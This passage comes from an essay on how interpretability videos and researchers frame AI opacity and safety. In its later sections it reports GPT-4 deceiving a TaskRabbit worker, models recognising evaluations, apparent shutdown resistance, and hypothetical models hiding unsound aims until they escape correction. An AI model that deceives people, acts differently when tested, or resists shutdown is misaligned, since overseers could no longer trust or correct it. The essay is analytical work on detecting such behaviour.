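| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The last row shows that Claude can use a fact without drawing on the J-space. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it wrote rhyming poems worse than a much smaller model. The lens also shows the chosen rhyme word at the start of the line, and swapping that word changes the line, which supports the earlier work on planning.

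The researchers chose the J-space's directions because they affect what Claude says, so that effect was expected, and they ran a stricter test. They split Claude's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They scaled both parts to the same strength and tried to use each to change which item Claude named from a category. The part inside brought the new item into Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

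The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, its readings from the first third of the model are mostly noise, and the limit of 25 directions is somewhat arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever workspace Claude has.

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the theory's developers, call the finding a landmark but list important differences between Claude and the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent in Claude, and Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. They also want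 better evidence that concepts enter the J-space all at once, as they do in the human workspace. Anthropic later found some signs of this in experiments.

Dehaene and Naccache point out that the character count Claude uses for line breaks normally stays outside the J-space and enters only when a task calls for it, such as a request to count silently. They suspect that a similar divide explains Claude's false account of addition, but say this isn't yet well enough documented. If they are right, Claude can report some of its internal activity but not the rest. That would fit another result in the workspace paper. After the researchers planted a concept in the J-space, Claude named it in most trials when asked what it had noticed. Hossenfelder couldn't have known about this in 2025, but it makes a blanket denial of self-knowledge harder to defend.

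### How the workspace reached the public

Anthropic again released a video, and described Claude in an accompanying post as silently reasoning "in its head". Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) counted more than 200 uses of "conscious" in the paper, but noted that Anthropic does not call its models conscious. The count is misleading without a definition. The researchers are interested in "conscious access", meaning that information is available for speech and reasoning, and take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

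Ten days later, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded with a 32-minute episode, *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?* (2026). Newport spends much of it explaining how a language model works, comparing its layers to tables of scholars who add notes to a text and pass it on. The main example is a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. The lens shows "Mars", and swapping it for "Earth" changes the answer from red to blue. Newport calls this good research but says it only confirms what experts already believed, and accuses Anthropic's publicists of being "disingenuous". Newport thinks they make the technology seem eerie so that people forget to ask how the company will make a profit.

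The criticism of the language is partly justified. Anthropic stresses in its public account that the J-space emerged "on its own" during training, and Newport rightly objects that this is true of everything a neural network learns. But Anthropic also says that the experiments can't show whether Claude feels anything, a caution Newport acknowledges.

But Newport also complains that Anthropic publishes glorified press releases instead of real papers, and the passages read out as the paper's introduction come from the account written for the public. The paper has the formulas, the controls and comparisons with older methods. The claim that nothing is new also goes too far. Most researchers would expect layers to build up useful notes, but that doesn't predict that multi-step reasoning would need a small, readable part of the activity that fluent writing hardly needs.

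Other channels were less sceptical. The YouTuber Matthew Berman titled a video *We just figured out how AI actually works (J-Space)*, about a year after the similar title on circuit tracing. Its description links to both the paper and the public account, so viewers can check its claims. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) discussed the limits of current probes. *J-Space* (2026), an independent technical article on Hugging Face, cautions against the headlines about consciousness and notes that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning and planned rhymes in 2025.

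### When a laboratory explains its own research

Anthropic decides which experiments to run on Claude, which results to publish and how to present them on video. It also benefits commercially if people find Claude impressive. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because they don't have its weights.

Anthropic has done several things to reduce this problem. It released circuit-tracing software for open models in May 2025 and said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps. It also published code for the Jacobian lens and invited outside commentary, for which Nanda reproduced some of the workspace findings on an open model. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache corresponded with its researchers while the paper was still being revised.

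The videos are more trustworthy on some points than on others. Researchers have found the two steps from Dallas to Austin in a model from another company, and Nanda's work gives the workspace some independent support. The claim that models plan ahead when writing verse has had a more mixed response outside Anthropic. Even where a finding holds up, nobody can yet explain why training produces it. Batson (2026) said in *Interpretability* in August that "we lack a strong theory" of how such structures arise.

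## Do the videos present opacity as a danger, a puzzle or a solved problem?

The five 3Blue1Brown and Welch Labs videos mostly present opacity as a puzzle, and one Welch Labs title suggests that researchers have solved it for a single small network. The researchers are curious too, but they usually say they also want to know whether people can trust a model that behaves well.

### The framing of each video

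Only *How might LLMs store facts* has a full transcript, which is needed to check how a video opens and closes, what reason it gives for caring about the topic, and whether it mentions harm, deception or control. Sanderson and Sun open with the sentence about Michael Jordan and ask how a model completes it and where such facts are stored. They describe the arithmetic as fairly simple but interpreting it as "exceedingly challenging".

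Sanderson appeals to curiosity. He promises "a very thought-provoking fact about higher dimensions", one he hadn't known before he studied transformers, and offers superposition as a possible reason why models are so hard to interpret. He ends by recommending some Anthropic posts and announcing a chapter on training. He never uses the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "deception".

Any verdict on the Welch Labs videos is provisional without transcripts. The time-stamped notes on the AlexNet video and on *The Dark Matter of AI* both stop before the halfway point, so Welch could talk about danger for ten minutes in either video and the notes would not show it.

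| Video | Evidence | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| *How might LLMs store facts* | Full transcript: understanding "remains unsolved", no safety reason, ends with the next lesson | Puzzle |
| *The moment we stopped understanding AI* | Title; opening note on trading understanding for performance | Puzzle, with a title that suggests a loss |
| *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* | Title; description asks about an ideal gas law for AI | Puzzle |
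| *The Dark Matter of AI* | Title; notes go from undiscovered features to steering | Puzzle that researchers have partly solved |
| *The most complex model we actually understand* | Title; main example is one small network, followed by one behaviour of Claude | Solved in one small case |

The AlexNet notes come closest to a warning. Five seconds in, Welch Labs apparently says that AI researchers gave up understanding in return for performance, and the note-taker tagged this passage "AIEthics" and "TrustInAI". Since understanding was lost, Welch may well present the change as something to regret, but the notes describe no harm that followed from it.

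Three of the eight notes on the Welch Labs video *The Dark Matter of AI*, covering instruction tuning, mechanistic interpretability and steering, are tagged "AISafety". The note-taker chose these tags, so they don't show whether Welch connects the subjects with safety. The note on steering also mentions control, but it refers to researchers' new ability to control a model rather than the risk of people losing control.

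None of the five titles presents opacity in general as a solved problem. Even the December 2025 title, the most confident of them, implies that larger networks remain opaque.

### The reasons researchers give

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 paper on Claude's features, mentions AI safety in its second sentence. Templeton and colleagues recall a worry that sparse autoencoders would not work on large models and so could not contribute to safety in practice. They then list features that may be connected with ways AI could cause harm, including deception, biological weapons, backdoors in code, open and subtle bias, and power-seeking. The power-seeking features include the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

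Viewers of the AlexNet video could easily miss this motive. Welch Labs links to the paper in the video's description as "Great LLM Explainability work", which is accurate but leaves out what the explanations are for.

Google DeepMind announced the Gemma autoencoders on 31 July 2024 as a way of "helping the safety community". The team hoped they would lead to better safeguards against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, and to protection against deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents. The announcement uses Michael Jordan and basketball as its example of a fact that a model's early layers might recall. Sanderson's video, published exactly a month later, uses the same example to teach geometry. He took it from the team's earlier posts, so he didn't cut a safety argument out of this text.

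Similarly, Welch's December 2025 video is mainly about the network that adds like a clock, which Nanda presented in the first part of *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop shortly before the Gemma release. Nanda used the network to persuade sceptics that it is possible to understand a neural network at all. Nanda then argued that the workshop should care because developers might one day build an AGI, a system about as capable as people across most tasks, and be unable to tell whether it shares their aims or is "just biding its time". Without a way to measure what a model is thinking, Nanda said, they couldn't train it to think differently or check whether their other safety methods had worked.

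The videos change superposition more than any other idea they take from the researchers. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes the most ambitious safety goal as being able to say that a model "will never deliberately do X" in any situation it could face. To say this, researchers would need to find all the model's features and show that none takes part in deliberately doing X. Superposition makes this difficult because a rare feature can occupy a direction that nobody has examined, and the model might behave quite differently when that feature becomes active.

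Olah names the size of models as a second obstacle but is more hopeful about it, partly because AI could do some of the work. He thinks the whole field's usefulness for safety will "rise or fall" with superposition. Sanderson explains how superposition could help a model store more ideas but doesn't mention that it can also hide unexpected behaviour.

But researchers also describe the motive that Sanderson presents. At the end of the same talk, Olah says that the belief that neural networks are full of beautiful structure is more emotionally motivating than safety, and calls this belief "only perhaps semi-rational". Nanda calls interpretability "a really fun nerd snipe", meaning a problem so absorbing that clever people struggle to leave it alone. The videos accurately describe this reason for doing the work but omit safety.

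Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives a much longer list of problems that opacity causes:

- Developers can only find jailbreaks by trying them, whereas a view of the model's inside might let them block whole classes at once.
- Banks can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation.
- Biologists can get good predictions about proteins from a model without learning any biology from them.
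- Nobody can judge well whether a model is sentient.

Some of these problems exist even if no AI ever deceives anyone, so a video maker who finds AI deception too speculative could still mention the mortgage applicant.

Amodei also has his own interests. He is chief executive of Anthropic, and he writes that the company will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage. He also uses the essay to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. He describes past results generously, crediting Anthropic with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although most of the entries in that dictionary were dead.

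### The argument from opacity to risk

The safety argument has five steps:

1. Developers judge a model mainly by how it behaves in tests.
2. Good behaviour has two possible explanations. The model may have the aims its developers intended, or it may have other aims and behave well because that serves them during testing.
3. A model of the second kind might behave badly later, when it has more freedom or no longer expects anyone to correct it.
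4. The two kinds of model would reach their good behaviour by different computations, so looking inside might tell them apart.
5. Present tools can't do this reliably.

Amodei compares the second step to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but nobody would rely on them. In his talk, Nanda gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Testers told the model to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. GPT-4 misled the worker and succeeded. The testers knew why it had misled the worker because it had written its reasoning in a scratchpad they could read. Nanda took the case as proof that a model can arrive at deception as a means to an end, though he was not afraid of GPT-4 itself.

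Models can also recognise tests. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research showed that Claude can tell when someone is evaluating it and sometimes guesses exactly what the test is for. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although recognising a test doesn't mean that Claude has hidden aims.

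Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have unsound aims. All 900 sound models pass the behavioural tests, and so do 95 of the unsound ones, which recognise the tests. A test of the models' internal activity then catches 80% of those 95 and wrongly flags 5% of the sound models.

| Stage | Sound models | Unsound models | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
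| After the behavioural tests | 900 | 95 | 9.5% |
| After the internal test | 855 | 19 | 2.2% |

The behavioural tests achieve almost nothing here, while a mediocre internal test removes most of the danger, though 19 unsound models still get through. To cut the share to one in a thousand, the internal test would have to catch more than 99% of the unsound models that reach it. The example also assumes that unsound models that pass the behavioural tests are no more likely than others to pass the internal test. If they are more likely, the internal test adds less.

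The fourth step has some experimental support. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The written summary of Wiblin's interview makes the stronger claim that the teams with sparse autoencoders won. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find. When a developer checks a new model without knowing whether it has a flaw, finding nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the search was poor.

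### Why looking inside may not be enough

Nanda used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards for powerful AI highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues against this view. He writes that people rightly point out that a clever deceiver could pass any behavioural test, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Its tools make errors and miss things hidden by superposition. Finding a sign of deception is also much easier than proving there is none, because researchers who had explained 99% of a model could still have missed the part that matters.

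One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda also objected that an autoencoder's reconstruction might carry information nobody has understood, for example in the exact values of its features, so a copy built from "understood" parts could still contain the deception.

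Nanda wants developers to combine several imperfect methods, including some that only need a model's inputs and outputs. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or edit that text so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also question many copies separately and look for contradictions, or set traps in which a deceptive model would reveal itself. Tools that examine a model's internals would still be useful because they are likely to fail in different cases.

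A reader raised a good objection to relying on what models write. Companies train their products to sound friendly and honest much more heavily than researchers train their experimental models. A commercial model may therefore have learned to say reassuring things whatever is going on inside it, in which case its internal activity would be better evidence. Nanda agreed in principle and said he had tried to choose methods that could still work after such training.

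He also says he is not that confident in a forecast about the limits of a whole field, and he makes an exception for a future in which many AI systems do the research. He later corrected the post because he had first argued against a stronger claim than Amodei makes in his essay.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, goes further and argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when countering deception. One case in Wiblin's interview supports this. The research group Palisade had reported that models resisted being shut down while they worked on maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan simply read the models' chains of thought and found that they were trying to finish the problems. The models stopped resisting when he told them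 that allowing the shutdown mattered more.

The critics seem to be right about some elaborate tools, but not about evidence from inside models in general. Linear probes, which beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts, also read a model's internal activity. They use little enough compute to run on every request, while a second language model that reads all the text might use a hundred times as much.

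By July 2025, Nanda described interpretability as having a "high chance of medium big deal", where he had once seen a low chance of an enormous one. At the start of December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that his team no longer aimed to understand models completely and would choose work it could test against concrete safety goals. Nineteen days later, Welch Labs released *The most complex model we actually understand*, whose main example is the best success of the older approach. The explanation of that network is as good as it ever was, but a viewer who goes by the title could easily take it for the first of many such explanations, when Nanda, who led the work, had just stopped trying to explain larger models in the same way.

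### Channels that start with the risk

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI safety and related subjects, released *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?* in 2024. The script by Arthur Frost begins with an AI that researchers trained to detect the risk of heart disease from pictures of people's eyes. The AI also learned to tell people's sex from the pictures, and the researchers weren't sure how. Frost then mentions that people use such models in hiring, health care and criminal justice, and that many experts think AI might one day threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. According to the text posted with the film, understanding these networks is useful "especially for safety purposes".

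After this opening, the film becomes a science lesson much like those of the other two channels. It explains how researchers studied Google's InceptionV1. One part of the network seems to detect dogs, but a synthetic image that activates it strongly shows a snout with another snout inside it. For simple features, such as curves, researchers could work out from the weights how the network detects them. They also wrote their own curve detectors and put them into the network to see whether it still worked. Frost compares this work to natural science, where experiments gradually build confidence, rather than to mathematical proof.

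That comparison is useful for thinking about safety, but Frost never explains that a model could behave well for the wrong reasons. Viewers hear that experts are worried without learning why opacity in particular is a reason to worry. He comes closest near the end, when he says that researchers can sometimes read a more accurate answer from a language model's internal activity than the one it gives, so models in some sense "aren't telling us what they know". He then tells viewers to "make of that what you will".

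A model that has learned to predict human writing may repeat a common mistake because people often write it, even if its internal activity also contains the right answer. This gap between output and internal activity is a reason to look inside models, but a viewer could mistake it for evidence that models want to deceive people.

Wiblin's interview with Nanda, which is also on YouTube, is long enough to cover the whole argument. It opens with a warning that nobody can tell which models, if any, people should trust to advise governments or operate weapons. Although the interview puts safety first, Nanda spends part of it explaining why some of the evidence, including the apparent resistance to shutdown, is less frightening than it looks. He says he wants decision-makers to believe his team when something really is dangerous, so the team has to tell them when a demonstration isn't.

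Long episodes also simplify the research. According to the episode's summary, linear probes identify harmful prompts with "99.9% accuracy". This figure is probably the AUROC of 0.999 from the Google DeepMind study, which is not the share of prompts that a probe classifies correctly.

### Should a mathematics lesson mention risk?

Sanderson had good reason to leave risk out. He wanted to make the steps of an MLP memorable, and the matrix multiplication he explains works the same way whether or not AI is dangerous. The safety argument has several steps, and researchers disagree about the last ones. If he had only mentioned that experts were worried, he would have asked viewers to accept on authority a claim far less certain than the rest of the lesson. The brief mention of risk in Frost's film explains very little.

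The work behind the example also had little to do with safety testing, since a model that gets an athlete's sport wrong puts no one in danger. A video explaining such work doesn't have to mention safety, even if people concerned about safety pay for some of the research.

But besides teaching the arithmetic, Sanderson tells viewers about the researchers, their hypothesis and the tool they use to find "what the true features are". Viewers who hear nothing about safety will probably assume that the researchers are just curious. Many are, but curiosity doesn't explain why AI companies have made this work part of their safety research. The omission also makes the problem sound as if it can wait, like an unsolved problem in geometry, even though companies are already selling models that nobody can explain.

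The missing reason wouldn't take long to explain either. *The Story So Far*, a written explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives both motives in a few sentences. Understanding AI would be scientifically interesting, perhaps even for the study of the human mind, and it could help people find and redesign the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias. The second motive is optimistic, since researchers have trouble even finding such circuits reliably, but readers learn what the work is for.

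The omission seems acceptable in *How might LLMs store facts*, where superposition takes up only the last few minutes of a lesson on something else, though a sentence about it where Sanderson recommends further reading would have improved the video. The omission would be harder to justify in *The Dark Matter of AI*, which is entirely about the attempt to extract features from models and uses demonstration models from two laboratories that both give safety as a purpose. Welch may discuss this in the part of the video that the notes don't cover, so it would be unfair to count it against him.

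### What viewers take away

The only evidence of what viewers take away from these videos seems to be their own comments and notes, which are anecdotal. No study appears to have measured what viewers believed before and after watching.

A copy of the AlexNet video's page, saved at about 342,000 views, shows 19 comments. Most praise the animation or the explanation, including one from someone who had worked in the field for ten years. Others recall neural networks in the 1990s or compare the filters to cells in the eye. One viewer jokes that the moment people stopped understanding AI seems to be the moment it started working. None expresses fear of AI, despite the video's title. But people who comment on a video aren't typical of those who watch it, and the page may show only the most popular comments.

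On a discussion page for the Rational Animations film *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, one commenter called the first half "entirely dumb" for making neural networks seem mysterious, and insisted that people know exactly why image-recognition models do what they do. But the film includes a counterexample, a part of InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars for reasons that researchers could only guess at. The commenter may have rejected the idea of opacity because the film introduced it so dramatically, or may have already thought these models were well understood.

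An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could show one group the original *How might LLMs store facts* and another group a version with one added sentence about safety. Before and after the video, they could ask both groups how well they think anyone understands these models and how much that worries them.
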